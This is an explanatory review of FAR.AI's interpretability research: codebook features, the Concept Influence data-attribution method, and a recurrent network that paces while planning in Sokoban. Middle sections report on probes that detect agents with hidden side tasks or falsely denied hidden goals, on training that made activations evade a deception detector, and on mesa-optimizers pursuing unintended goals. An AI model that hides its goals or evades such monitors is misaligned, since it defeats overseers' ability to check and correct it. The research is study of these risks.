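# FAR.AI's interpretability posts: codebook features and the planning network that plays Sokoban

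## What has FAR.AI published on interpretability, and what must a reader know first?

FAR.AI is a non-profit institute that researches AI safety and security. It was founded in 2022, according to *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop*. The institute's front page, *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*, lists Adam Gleave as co-founder and chief executive and Karl Berzins as co-founder and president. FAR.AI also makes grants, runs workshops and tests AI companies' models before release. Part of its research is interpretability, the study of what information a neural network holds, in what form, and by what steps it turns an input into an output.

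### Posts and papers

FAR.AI publishes its results mainly as papers, and for some of them it adds a blog post for a wider audience. The blog has three research posts under interpretability:

- 18 October 2023: *Codebook Features*, by Tamkin, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023), on rebuilding a language model so that its internal states become short lists of on-or-off codes.
- 23 July 2024: *Pacing Outside the Box*, by Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), on a small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban and seems to walk in circles to gain time for planning.
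- 18 February 2026: *Concept Influence*, by Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), on finding the training data behind a model's behaviour.

An April 2026 report on a deception workshop also carries the interpretability label, among several others.

The posts are summaries, and some are very short. The codebook features post has five paragraphs and refers readers to the paper for the rest. The Sokoban post is longer and has charts, but it describes the work as of July 2024, when the researchers had studied only the network's behaviour and called its internal planning process mysterious. A later version of the paper adds measurements of the network's internals.

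FAR.AI lists at least sixteen papers under interpretability, and most of them have no post. The list includes a benchmark of networks with known inner workings, a January 2025 review of the field's open problems, and two later studies of the Sokoban network.

In August 2026, FAR.AI's page for one of those later studies, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), had the wrong abstract. The abstract belongs to an earlier paper, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), which covers the pacing and the network's performance on larger puzzles. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* partially reverse-engineers the network, explaining where it stores future moves and how its weights build them into a route.

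### Reading a network's activations

A neural network is roughly a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes on a new list. The list a layer produces for a given input is the layer's activation. A layer with three neurons might turn the word "cat" into (0.2, −1.3, 0.7) and the word "dog" into (0.3, −1.1, 0.9). Real layers often have hundreds or thousands of neurons.

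Reading an activation one neuron at a time often fails. One reason is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons, so single neurons respond to unrelated things. For example, two neurons can store three features of a sentence (it mentions an animal, it is in French, it is about money) as the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point 120 degrees apart. A French sentence and a sentence about money both put −0.5 on the first neuron, so that neuron alone cannot separate them, although the two together can. This arrangement works as long as the features seldom occur together. In a French sentence about money, the two directions add up to (−1, 0), which leaves no trace of either feature on the second neuron.

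Codebook features are one attempt to get around this problem. Another is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to express a trained model's activations as a sum of a few features.

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, trained to predict a single chosen fact from a network's activations. To build a probe for French, a researcher collects the activations for a few thousand sentences, labels each sentence as French or not, and fits a list of weights *p*. The probe multiplies each number in the activation *h* by its weight and adds the results to get the score *p · h*. In the two-neuron example, *p* = (0, 1) would work because a French sentence scores 0.87, a sentence about an animal scores 0, and a sentence about money scores −0.87.

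A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Suppose a network grades essays on spelling, and its activation holds both the essay's length and its count of errors, but only the error count affects the grade. A probe will still read off the length perfectly. In the 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues therefore follow earlier researchers in adding a causal intervention. They change the activation so that the probe's reading changes, and check whether the network's behaviour changes to match. In the essay example, doubling the stored error count lowers the grade, while doubling the stored length leaves it unchanged.

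### From probes to training data and deception

*Concept Influence* uses directions like *p* to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data. The established tool for this is the influence function, which estimates how a behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. For an example *z* and a measured behaviour *φ*, the influence is

−∇*φ*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here ∇*L*(*z*) describes how the model's error on *z* varies with its weights, ∇*φ* describes how the behaviour varies with them, and *H*⁻¹ corrects for the curvature of the training error. Researchers usually take *φ* to be the error on a single test answer, and the highest-ranked examples then tend to share that answer's words rather than its meaning. Kowal and colleagues instead take *φ* to be *v · a*, the strength of a concept in the activation *a*. The vector *v* is a direction for a concept such as "evil"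 replies, taken from a probe or a sparse autoencoder.

They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, with four sets of training data. Each set was half harmless examples and half bad ones: objectionable opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or faulty maths solutions. They ranked the examples, removed the most influential, trained the model again, and had another language model score its answers for "evil" from 0 to 100. Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four sets. They also ran the reverse test on insecure code, training on only the top-ranked examples, which produced a score of about 10, compared with about 1 for the full set.

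The post's summary cites a speed-up of more than 20 times, which only a shortcut called the Vector Filter achieves. On 1,000 examples, the full method, Concept Influence, took 1,170 seconds, about the same as influence functions, which took 1,161. The Vector Filter drops the gradients and scores each training example by *v · a*. It took 57 seconds, 20.4 times faster than influence functions. Another shortcut, Projection Difference, also subtracts the score of the model's own answer to the same prompt. It took 142 seconds, 8.2 times faster than influence functions, although the post gives "over 20×" for both shortcuts.

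These shortcuts are weakest under distribution shift, when the training data look unlike the behaviour being traced. On the faulty maths solutions, the Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. It can do very well on ordinary data. Kowal and colleagues trained a related model on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by people. Training on only the 5% of examples that the Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same score for following instructions as training on the whole set, and an evil score of 0.8 instead of about 2.3.

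FAR.AI's focus has since shifted. As of November 2026, it lists two research agendas, security and deception, and puts methods that read a model's internals under deception. The deception team's reason, given in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), is that without a reliable way to detect deception, nobody can trust a safety test to show how a model is really disposed to act.

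*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports the most substantial result so far. It trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, each labelled for whether the model states something it believes to be false, then tested them on AI agents, some of them instructed to carry out a hidden side task. Scores are AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random bad case above a random good one, so guessing gives 50%. In a set of test scenarios called SHADE-Arena, the best probe scored 98.7%, against 97.7% for the best monitor that reads an agent's actions but not its reasoning. The margin is small, but the probes cost far less to run. In another test, two models both denied having the same hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely. A probe separated their transcripts with a score of 99.5%, even though the transcripts had the same structure.

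A probe used as a monitor only has to detect lying accurately, so it matters less whether the network itself uses the signal the probe reads. But if that signal is only correlated with lying, further training may break the correlation. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (February 2026) describes this happening in a coding task, where activations drifted during training until the detector no longer fired. A large enough penalty for detected deception, combined with a tight limit on how far the model could move from its starting point, could keep the model honest. *SynthDeception*, a post from 9 November 2026, adds a synthetic set of realistic agent scenarios for training and testing such probes.

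### Sokoban and learned planning

Sokoban is a Japanese puzzle video game that Hiroyuki Imabayashi created in 1981; the name means "warehouse keeper". The player moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right, on a grid of walls and floor. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free. The player can push only one box at a time and cannot pull boxes. A level ends when every box is on a target.

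The ban on pulling makes some mistakes permanent. In this small level `#` is a wall, `@` the player, `$` a box and `.` the target:

```
######
#    #
# $@ #
#  . #
######
```

The solution takes eight moves. The player walks round to the left of the box, pushes it one square right, walks round to the top and pushes it down onto the target. If the player instead steps left on the first move, this pushes the box against the left wall and makes the level unsolvable, because the player would have to stand inside the wall to push it back. The player can still push the box up or down, but only into a corner, and the target is in another column.

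FAR.AI's network trained on 10 by 10 boards with walls round the edge, four boxes and four targets. On these boards, a push may make the level unsolvable many moves before the consequences show, and a box that blocks a corridor can be as bad as one in a corner. Sokoban in general is PSPACE-complete, so a fast method for solving every level, which nobody has found, would also give a fast method for every problem that a computer can solve in a reasonable amount of memory.

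The network learned by model-free reinforcement learning, which means it learned from reward alone, with no built-in model of how actions change the world. A chess program that tries out moves on an internal board has such a model because its programmers wrote in the rules. The Sokoban network received only the picture of the board and a running score. In Taufeeque and colleagues' set-up, each move subtracts 0.1, pushing a box onto a target adds 1, pushing it off subtracts 1, and finishing the level adds 10. On the small level above, the eight-move solution would score 1 + 10 − 0.8 = 10.2. After the wrong first push, a player who wandered until the limit of 120 moves would finish on −12, but nothing in the score would identify that push as the mistake.

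The network is also recurrent, which means it carries some of its activation over from one step to the next. A simple recurrent network could keep a running total, so given 3, 4 and 5 in turn, it would hold 3, then 7, then 12. A network without this memory could not get 12 from the 5 alone. Recurrence also lets a network keep computing when the board stays the same, because it can process that board again from a different internal state. A recurrent player could therefore use spare moves to work out a route before it pushes a box.

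Safety researchers care whether a network plans because a system that plans can pursue a goal in situations its training never covered, and that goal may not be the one its designers intended. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) introduced the standard terms for this concern. It calls the learning algorithm the base optimizer, because the algorithm searches for weights that score well. Most trained networks are not optimizers themselves. An image classifier, for example, just maps pictures to labels. A trained network that runs its own internal optimization process to pursue a goal is a mesa-optimizer, and its goal may differ from the one it was trained on.

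Suppose the targets were along the bottom wall in every training level. A network could earn full reward by planning how to get boxes to the bottom. On a new level with the targets at the top, it would still plan, perhaps very well, but push every box the wrong way. A network with only fixed habits might fail there too, but probably less systematically.

Taufeeque and colleagues present the Sokoban post as a first step in a programme to detect mesa-optimizers automatically and to understand and change their goals. Their network could plan ahead without being a mesa-optimizer. It might hold a single route in its activations and improve it by rules of thumb, without ever comparing routes by how well each would turn out.

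## What are codebook features, and do they make a language model readable and steerable?

Codebook features make a language model easier to read by restricting what its activations can be. Tamkin and colleagues alter a trained model so that chosen parts can only output sums of a few vectors, called codes, from a fixed list, called the codebook. Each code is either on or off, so a researcher can describe a part's output by naming the codes that are on.

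### From an activation to a few codes

A codebook takes in an activation *a* and compares it with every code *c* by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

sim(*a*, *c*) = *a · c* / (|*a*| |*c*|)

The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The codebook picks the *k* most similar codes, adds them up and passes on the sum in place of *a*.

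Suppose *a* is (3, 4) and the codebook holds (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (−1, 0). The cosine similarities are 0.6, 0.8, 0.99 and −0.6. With *k* = 1 the output is (1, 1), and with *k* = 2 it is (1, 1) + (0, 1) = (1, 2). The activation (6, 8) would give the same outputs, because cosine similarity ignores length. The real codebooks usually hold 10,000 codes, and *k* ranges from 1 to 128.

Language models are transformers. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and an MLP block, which processes each word position on its own. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream. Tamkin and colleagues put codebooks on the attention heads, after the MLP blocks, or both. The codebook always comes before the addition, so the running total passes from layer to layer without going through a codebook.

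Further training of an already trained model minimises the sum of two losses. The usual language-modelling loss penalises the model for giving the actual next token (a word or piece of a word) a low probability. The reconstruction loss is the mean squared difference between the codebook's output and the activation it replaced. It keeps the codes at a sensible length, since cosine similarity doesn't stop them growing. It moves only the codes towards the activations, because letting it move the activations as well damaged the model.

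Choosing codes makes training difficult because training relies on small adjustments. If (3, 4) becomes (3.01, 4), the network chooses the same code and the output doesn't change, so training has no slope to follow. The straight-through estimator is a standard way around this. It ignores the choosing step when the error signal travels back through the network. The chosen codes receive the signal, the others receive nothing, and the signal continues to earlier layers.

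The rest of the model has to change along with the codes. In a test on Wikipedia text, training everything together gave a next-token accuracy of 46%, compared with 31% for training only the codebooks.

### A test with known features

Tamkin and colleagues first tried the method on data whose features they knew in advance. They built a finite state machine, a set of states with rules about which state may follow which. It had 100 states, each with ten equally likely successors. The training text consisted of walks through the machine, with each state written as two digits, so 18, 00, 39 became 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9. To predict the next digit well, a model must identify the walk's current state.

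The researchers trained a small four-layer transformer with 128 neurons in each MLP layer. The model has to use superposition because the useful features outnumber the neurons. They include the machine's 100 states and 686 combinations of a state and the digit after it. After adding codebooks with *k* = 1 to both attention heads and MLP blocks, the researchers found codes that fire on particular states, such as one that fires on the 0 of state 40. These codes had an average precision of 97.1%, which is the share of firings in which the machine was in the matching state. The best single neuron for each code, with its threshold set to catch the same share of cases, had an average precision of 70.5%.

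To test whether the codes causally affect the model's predictions, the researchers replaced the active code with one belonging to another state and compared the resulting prediction with the target, which is what the model would predict in that other state. Across 500 random transitions, swapping the state codes in the MLP layers moved the predictions most of the way to the target. Swapping codes that represent a state and a digit together made the predictions almost identical to it. A swap in a single MLP layer did much less, so the model seems to store the state in several layers.

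In the later layers, some codes stand for several states. The last MLP codebook used only 247 of its 10,000 codes, fewer than the number of combinations. States that shared a code tended to have similar next states, which makes sense if the later layers represent the next digit rather than the current state.

Adding codebooks also made this model much worse at following the permitted transitions. When it generated its own sequences, the share of transitions that were permitted fell from 96.77% to 63.65%. Its next-token accuracy fell only from 46.36% to 45.27%, but that measure is insensitive here because the next state is random and even a perfect model has to guess. With codebooks on the attention heads alone, 96.39% of transitions were permitted, but the state codes are in the MLP layers. With codebooks in both places, the model needed *k* = 128 to get back to 95.82%, and a list of 128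 codes is much harder to read than a single code.

### Reading and steering language models

The two main language models are a one-layer model with 21 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories, and a 24-layer model with 410 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia articles. Both have codebooks only on the attention heads, with *k* = 8. Their MLP blocks still add dense activations to the residual stream, so the codes describe only part of what each layer does.

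Some codes in the larger model fire on months after a preposition, names beginning with B, or units of area, and some in the small model fire on words about fighting or negative emotions. A code does not always fire on the expected word. The fighting code can fire on "the" and skip the "quarrel" next to it, perhaps because the model stores information about a word on neighbouring words and retrieves it later.

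To compare codes with neurons, Tamkin and colleagues wrote search patterns for simple features, such as a 2 followed by three digits for years from 2000 on. The codes' average precision was more than 30% higher than that of the best neurons. But they chose codes that looked interpretable and wrote the patterns to fit them, which, as they acknowledge, favours the codes. Searching all the neurons for the best match to each pattern only partly offsets this. The experiment shows that some codes match a feature much more precisely than any neuron does, but not how many. Tamkin and colleagues write in a post on Stanford's AI blog that many codes in the larger model look uninterpretable at a glance.

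To steer the models, the researchers looked for codes that were active on more than half the tokens of a passage and picked by hand the ones tied to a topic. They then turned these codes on at every token while the model wrote. In the small model, turning on eight dragon codes raised the share of stories mentioning dragons from 2.5% to 65%, and turning on fire codes raised the share mentioning fire from 2.5% to 100%. In the larger model, replacing one of the eight active codes in each relevant codebook raised the share of outputs mentioning football from 7.5% to 47.5%, and replacing all eight raised it to 95%.

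These large effects show that the codes influence the output, but the scoring was crude. A text counted as being about football if it contained a word such as "goal", "player" or "league", and about video games if it contained "game". All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 texts per condition. The steered stories are mostly grammatical but often incoherent. For example, one begins with a big cake that wants to escape and explore the world.

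The October 2023 preprint demonstrates steering only for topics. The version that Tamkin and colleagues published at ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, adds steering for the gender of pronouns. Steering a model's style, honesty or willingness to follow a harmful request would be a harder test, and more relevant to safety.

### How much accuracy does the model lose?

In the FAR.AI post, Tamkin and colleagues write that next-token accuracy usually falls by less than 5%, even when the codebook cuts the information in an activation by a factor of more than 100. The results for the 410M model, all on Wikipedia text, suggest that this claim is too optimistic. The last column applies the paper's own formula for information to all the codebooks in a layer.

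| Codebooks | Accuracy | Fall in points | Relative fall | Compression per layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50.52% | – | – | – |
| Attention, *k* = 8 | 46.68% | 3.8 | 7.6% | 11 times |
| Attention, *k* = 64 | 48.44% | 2.1 | 4.1% | 1.8 times |
| MLP, *k* = 100 | 42.47% | 8.1 | 15.9% | 20 times |
| MLP in 16 groups, *k* = 64 each | 48.46% | 2.1 | 4.1% | 1.8 times |

If "5%" means percentage points, the claim holds for three of the four codebook models. If it means a relative fall, the claim fails for the first attention model, which was used for the steering results. That model is about as accurate as a fine-tuned 160M model without codebooks, which scores 46.75%. The codebooks therefore reduce accuracy about as much as making the model 60% smaller. The children's-story model's accuracy fell less, from 59.27% to 57.91%.

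The factor of more than 100 comes from a calculation in an appendix. An activation of 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 16,384 bits. There are about 2⁹¹ ways to choose eight codes out of 10,000, so eight codes carry at most 91 bits, 180 times fewer. But the 410M model has 16 attention heads per layer, each with its own codebook, so a layer can pass on 16 × 91 = 1,456 bits, and the real factor is 11. A factor of 180 would be right for a layer with one such codebook. The two models that lose the least accuracy compress by less than a factor of two.

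The finite-state model with *k* = 1 comes closest to combining a hundredfold compression with a small loss, which none of the 410M models does. Its MLP codebooks compress 2,048 bits into 14, a factor of 146, and next-token accuracy falls by about one point. But the model makes a forbidden transition more than a third of the time.

The codebooks also slow the model down. The 410M model generated 14.8 tokens per second without them and 4.6 with them, or 7.2 with a faster search for the nearest codes.

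### Codebooks and sparse autoencoders

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) became the more popular method. An early example is *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (ICLR 2024). An SAE's first layer, the encoder, turns an activation into a strength for each of many features, and a penalty or cut-off in training keeps most strengths at or near zero. The second layer, the decoder, multiplies each feature's vector by its strength and adds the results. Training makes this sum as close as possible to the original activation. An SAE with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) can represent (3, 4) exactly, as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), whereas the small codebook above can get no closer than (1, 2) with two codes.

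Tamkin and colleagues see varying feature strengths as a drawback. If a feature has a strength of 0.52, higher than on 90% of inputs, it is unclear whether the feature is present. One direction could also mean different things at low, medium and high strength, and researchers could overlook information in weak activations. A code has only one strength, so it avoids these problems. Some features, such as how positive a review is, do come in degrees, but Tamkin and colleagues argue that a model can represent them with several codes, or with one for each level. They accept that a single code can still stand for several features, as it did in the finite-state model.

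*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) tested the value of on-or-off features more directly. The researchers trained SAEs and transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict an MLP block's output from its input. In half of them, they forced every feature's strength to be 0 or 1. A language model wrote a description of each feature, and a second step checked how well the description predicted where the feature fired. In an unweighted average, the on-or-off features scored as well as ordinary ones or better. But some on-or-off features fired on more than half of all tokens and had no recognisable meaning, while no ordinary feature fired on more than 10%. When the researchers weighted features by how often they fire, ordinary features scored slightly higher. They suspect that the confusing information moved from weak activations into these very frequent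 features.

This is evidence against the idea that on-or-off features are inherently cleaner. It is weaker evidence about codebook features, because Quirke and colleagues kept the underlying model frozen. A model trained together with its codebooks might learn to separate its features better, but nobody seems to have run that comparison.

Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) got a better result for discrete codes in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*. Their method assigns each word a single code from a lower layer and uses it to help predict the activations of a higher one. They removed the direction of the most important code from a sentence's activation and measured how much worse a probe then did at tasks such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones. A larger drop suggests that the code captured something the probe relied on. Their codes beat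 both kinds of SAE they tried in 10 of 12 model and dataset combinations. Both losses were on the BERT model, and one was large. On news topics, accuracy fell by 13% with their codes and by 64% with the better SAE. The part of their system that predicts the higher layer also sees the original activations, so, unlike in a codebook model, the codes do not have to carry all the information.

The more basic difference is that an SAE approximately describes the original model, while a codebook is part of a new and usually weaker model. Because that model runs on the codebook's output, the codes leave nothing unexplained at the points where the codebook sits. SAEs lose a lot too. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that replacing activations in GPT-4 with the output of an SAE with 16 million features made it perform like a model trained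 with 10% of the computing power. However, that loss affects only the explanation, and a developer can keep running the original model. To get the benefit of codebooks in a deployed system, the developer would have to deploy the slower and less accurate version.

### Reception and later work

The codebook features paper was published at ICML, but few researchers seem to have adopted the method. FAR.AI itself used a sparse autoencoder instead in its later work on the Sokoban network. Papers that cite codebook features mostly treat them as one example of a wider idea.

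Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024) make the sharpest criticism of that idea in *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*. They studied IRIS, a game-playing system that turns each picture of its surroundings into a set of codes from a codebook of 512. For each code, they marked the parts of the pictures most closely tied to it and checked whether those parts looked alike across pictures. A handful of codes matched things like grass, water or stone, but for most codes the marked parts were hardly more consistent than random crops of the pictures.

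IRIS is a very different system. Its codebook learned to reconstruct images, and its training did not reward keeping each object in its own code. Eaton and colleagues did not test the effect of swapping codes, so their result does not invalidate the finite-state experiment. It does show that discrete codes are not always meaningful, so each model's codes need testing.

In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025) build on codebook features but object that codebooks make the model slower and non-standard, and that the evidence for them is mainly qualitative. The last criticism is a little harsh, given the precision scores and the swaps. Their alternative limits activity to the most relevant neurons and attention heads, but only during training, so the finished model is an ordinary transformer. In a model with 3.6 million parameters, it improved several measures of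 interpretability, although the activations surprisingly became less sparse overall.

Sharkey and colleagues group codebook features with other attempts to make models interpretable from the start. They judge that many attempts to make activations interpretable this way have not performed competitively and have allowed superposition to return.

More recent work constrains the weights. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models at OpenAI with most weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. For simple hand-made tasks, they could cut the model down to a small circuit and follow the computation from neuron to neuron. This reveals more than a list of active codes, which shows what a layer has stored but not how the weights produced it. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers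 Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the approach to single weights, using a language model to propose an explanation for each one without first choosing a task.

Weight-sparse models also trade off capability against readability. Making them larger improves the trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In November 2026, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed this as a problem, and noted that these models take much more compute to train than ordinary ones. Codebook features take less compute to add because they start from a trained model. Gao and colleagues report early signs that their method can help explain existing models too.

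## Does the Sokoban network stop to think?

FAR.AI's Sokoban network follows a DeepMind design. Guez, Mirza and colleagues built it for *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019) to find out whether reward alone could teach a fairly ordinary network to plan. Many definitions of planning require a system to look ahead using a model of its world. Guez and colleagues instead judged their network by its behaviour, arguing that a network could imitate a planner almost perfectly and still fail a definition based on inner workings.

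The researchers looked for three kinds of behaviour: coping with new situations, learning from little data, and playing better with more time. After a billion training steps, the network solved 99% of new Sokoban levels, against 96% for the next best design. When trained on only 10,000 levels, it did 6.5 points worse on new levels than on its training levels, while a smaller version did 33.5 points worse. After training on levels with four boxes, it lost only 3.5 points on levels with seven. Giving it up to ten extra steps of computation at the start raised its success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network gained nothing from the extra steps, so recurrence alone doesn't produce the effect.

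These results are consistent with planning, but *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raises the possibility that complex learned rules of thumb produce behaviour that only looks like planning.

### FAR.AI's replication

FAR.AI trained its own version and released it for other researchers to study. *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave) reported the first results in July 2024. Expanded versions of the paper followed in October 2024 and May 2025.

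The network is a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, or DRC. An LSTM is a recurrent layer with gates that control how much of its memory it keeps, overwrites and passes on. A ConvLSTM keeps a separate memory for every square of the board and updates each square from the 3 by 3 block around it, using the same weights everywhere. The version studied here, DRC(3,3), has three of these layers and runs the whole stack three times per move. Each move depends on nine layers of computation in sequence and on the memory carried over from earlier moves. Two layers at the start encode the picture of the board, and a small network at the end chooses the move and estimates the reward to come.

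Each of the nine layers passes information only one square in any direction. A shortcut gives every square some board-wide averages and maximums, but these carry little detail about where things are. Working out a long, winding route may therefore take more computation than the network does in one move.

The network is small, with 1.29 million weights. It trained for 2 billion steps on 900,000 levels. Guez and colleagues report a penalty of only 0.01 per step, while FAR.AI used 0.1, so by that figure a wasted move lost FAR.AI's network ten times as much reward.

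After training, the recurrent network solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels. A ResNet, a network with no memory between moves, solved 97.9% with more than twice as many weights. On the hard levels, the recurrent network solved 42.8% and the ResNet 26.2%. In the post, Taufeeque and colleagues treat this lead as further evidence that planning is useful. A comparison in the paper weakens that argument. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues saved copies of both networks throughout training, and copies that did equally well on ordinary levels also did about equally well on harder ones. So the recurrent network seems to be better at Sokoban in general, with no special advantage on the levels where planning should matter most.

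### What do thinking steps change?

To add a thinking step, the researchers show the network the opening board again and let its memory update, but do not carry out its chosen move. On 50,000 medium-difficulty levels, the success rate rose from 76.6% with no thinking steps to 81.3% with six. Adding more than six did not raise it further.

Guez and colleagues built the medium set from levels that a small DRC failed ten times with its memory wiped at every step. A network without memory does badly on these levels, so they are probably well suited to showing any benefit from extra recurrent computation.

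The gain is also a net figure. With six thinking steps, the network newly solved 6.9% of the levels but failed 2.2% that it had solved without them. It solved another 19% of all levels either way but with a better score after thinking, and 5% either way but with a worse score. A search procedure that always kept its best plan would not lose solutions when given more time.

The effect is even less regular on levels designed by people, which Garriga-Alonso and colleagues tested with a modified network that accepts larger boards. The network solved one level only after 128 thinking steps. It solved another with up to 16 steps but failed with 32 or more.

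The researchers used A*, a standard search algorithm, to find the shortest solution to each level. These solutions tended to be longer for levels that the network solved only with more thinking steps. The number of positions A* had to examine was much less closely related to the number of thinking steps needed, perhaps because different levels are difficult for the network and for A*. The post's text describes the result for solution length correctly, but the caption under its chart wrongly states that length does not change with thinking steps. In the paper's appendix, the same caption describes DRC(1,1), a smaller network, so this looks like a mix-up.

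Without thinking steps, the network often pushes boxes too soon. On levels that it solves only with six thinking steps, it places its first box about four steps earlier without them than with them. In one such level, it first pushes box C one square to the right and then goes back for box A, but by then box B can no longer reach its target. With six thinking steps, it pushes A first and solves the level.

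This haste may be a reasonable response to the reward. Each step lowers the score, so a player that acts quickly could score more on average even if it ruins some levels.

Taufeeque and colleagues add in the post that thinking delays the first three boxes but speeds up the fourth. The delay is good evidence that thinking makes the network play less greedily, but the result for the fourth box is hard to interpret. Without thinking steps, the network fails all of these levels, so it never has four boxes on targets at once. It can place a fourth box only after taking another off its target, and the average leaves out levels where it never does so.

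Most of the benefit from thinking steps appears within the first 70 million training steps, or 3.5% of the total. After that, the benefit keeps growing on hard levels but slowly shrinks on medium ones. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that it shrinks because medium levels are easier for the network and because the network gets better at creating extra thinking time when needed.

### Does pacing buy time?

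The idea that the network delays to get more time to compute came from watching it play. In one level, it walks down, up, down, up and down again before touching a box, then solves the puzzle. When given six thinking steps, it goes straight to the first box and plays the same solution.

The researchers counted cycles, which are sequences of moves that return the game to an earlier state. A step right followed by a step left is a cycle of length two if no box moves. They found 13,702 cycles on medium-difficulty levels, and most began within the first five steps, when the network has had the least time to compute.

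If cycles provide time to compute, thinking steps should make them unnecessary. Six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the cycles in the first five steps. The researchers also replaced individual cycles with the same number of thinking steps. In at least 60% of levels, the game then went through the same states as it had after the cycle for at least the next 30 moves, which is the median solution length on the ordinary training levels. In those cases, the network seems to gain nothing from a cycle except time to compute.

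Neither result shows what the network computes in that time, so Garriga-Alonso and colleagues used a probe that predicts future box pushes from the network's activations. They scored the probe's predictions with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both false predictions and missed pushes. The score rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and by 0.60 outside them. One chart in the paper gives 1.40 and 0.84 instead, but the ratio is similar.

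This is the most direct evidence that pacing helps with planning. The chart compares steps inside cycles with steps outside cycles from similar points in other levels, so the difference isn't just due to plans improving faster early in a game. However, the network may pace in levels where its initial plan is poor, and a poor plan has more room to improve. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) report that the plan changes faster while the network pauses, and take this as a sign that it seeks extra computation when it needs it.

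Pacing can also increase the expected reward. Six steps reduce the reward by 0.6 and finishing adds 10, so pacing is worthwhile if it raises the chance of finishing by more than roughly six percentage points. The average gain from six thinking steps on medium levels is smaller than that, although better plans can also save moves later. Pacing could therefore be worthwhile on difficult levels, though doing it on every level would probably be wasteful.

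### Could the cycles be mistakes?

Poor training, which could leave the network making wasted moves, seems unlikely to explain most of the pacing. The network solves nearly all ordinary levels after 2 billion steps of training, and thinking steps would not stop it from wandering if it did so out of general habit. The benefit of thinking steps on hard levels also grows during training, which suggests that training strengthens the network's use of extra computation there.

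Some cycles look accidental, since about a quarter of the early ones remain after six thinking steps. DRC(1,1), which has one layer and runs it once per move, also makes cycles at the start of levels, but thinking steps remove only about 60% of them. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that the weaker network makes more accidental cycles.

Repeated moves can also come from a failure to plan. In one training level, DRC(3,3) pushes a box onto a target, takes it off, puts another box there, and then keeps swapping the two. More time does not get it out of this loop.

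There is little evidence that the network represents its own pacing. A probe trained to detect whether the network was in a cycle reached an F1 score of only 31, compared with 12.8 for always answering yes. The network may have no internal signal for "wait and think". It could walk back and forth while its plan is too weak to determine its next move, and training would still favour this if the extra time led to better play.

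### The post's claims and their reception

Taufeeque and colleagues are more confident in the post than this evidence allows. They write that 82.39% of cycles "disappeared" when the network had N thinking steps before a cycle of length N, and that this "confirms" the network uses cycles to form a plan.

The July 2024 paper describes the measurement more carefully. In 82.39% of cases, no cycle started in the N steps after the thinking steps ended. The October 2024 version adds that after a real pacing cycle, 98.8% of games had no new cycle. Thinking steps therefore replace most pacing, but they are not a perfect substitute. The May 2025 version drops the figure.

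"Disappeared" is fair shorthand for the 82.39%, since the network was about to enter a cycle and usually didn't. "Confirms" is too strong, because the test measures only whether the network moves in circles, not whether it is forming a plan. In the July paper, pacing is a hypothesis that the results "suggest", and elsewhere the post describes the internal planning process as mysterious. The probe results in the later versions support the claim much better.

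The claims were stronger in the version on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites popular with AI safety researchers. Taufeeque and colleagues wrote there that the field had lacked a clear-cut mesa-optimizer to study "until now". They also wrote that the network no longer paces when it has time to think at the start, although the figure they gave was a 75% reduction in pacing.

The post received a small but mostly welcoming response. One commenter had long considered DeepMind's network among the best examples of a mesa-optimizer and was glad to see an open version. The reply was that it was a really good candidate, but that it remained to be seen how good, which is more cautious than the post's own claim. Another commenter suggested stretching a corridor in one of the levels, adding moves but no decisions, to see whether this disrupted the planning. The reply included an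 offer to run the test, but the thread contains no result.

A commenter raised the most important objection by asking how anyone could tell that the network used the extra time to plan. Thinking steps might just let it extract more complicated features from the board, as a deeper network without memory could. Six thinking steps add 54 layers of computation, so better play is not surprising either way. The commenter also pointed out that Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer requires an internal search through possibilities, which better play does not establish.

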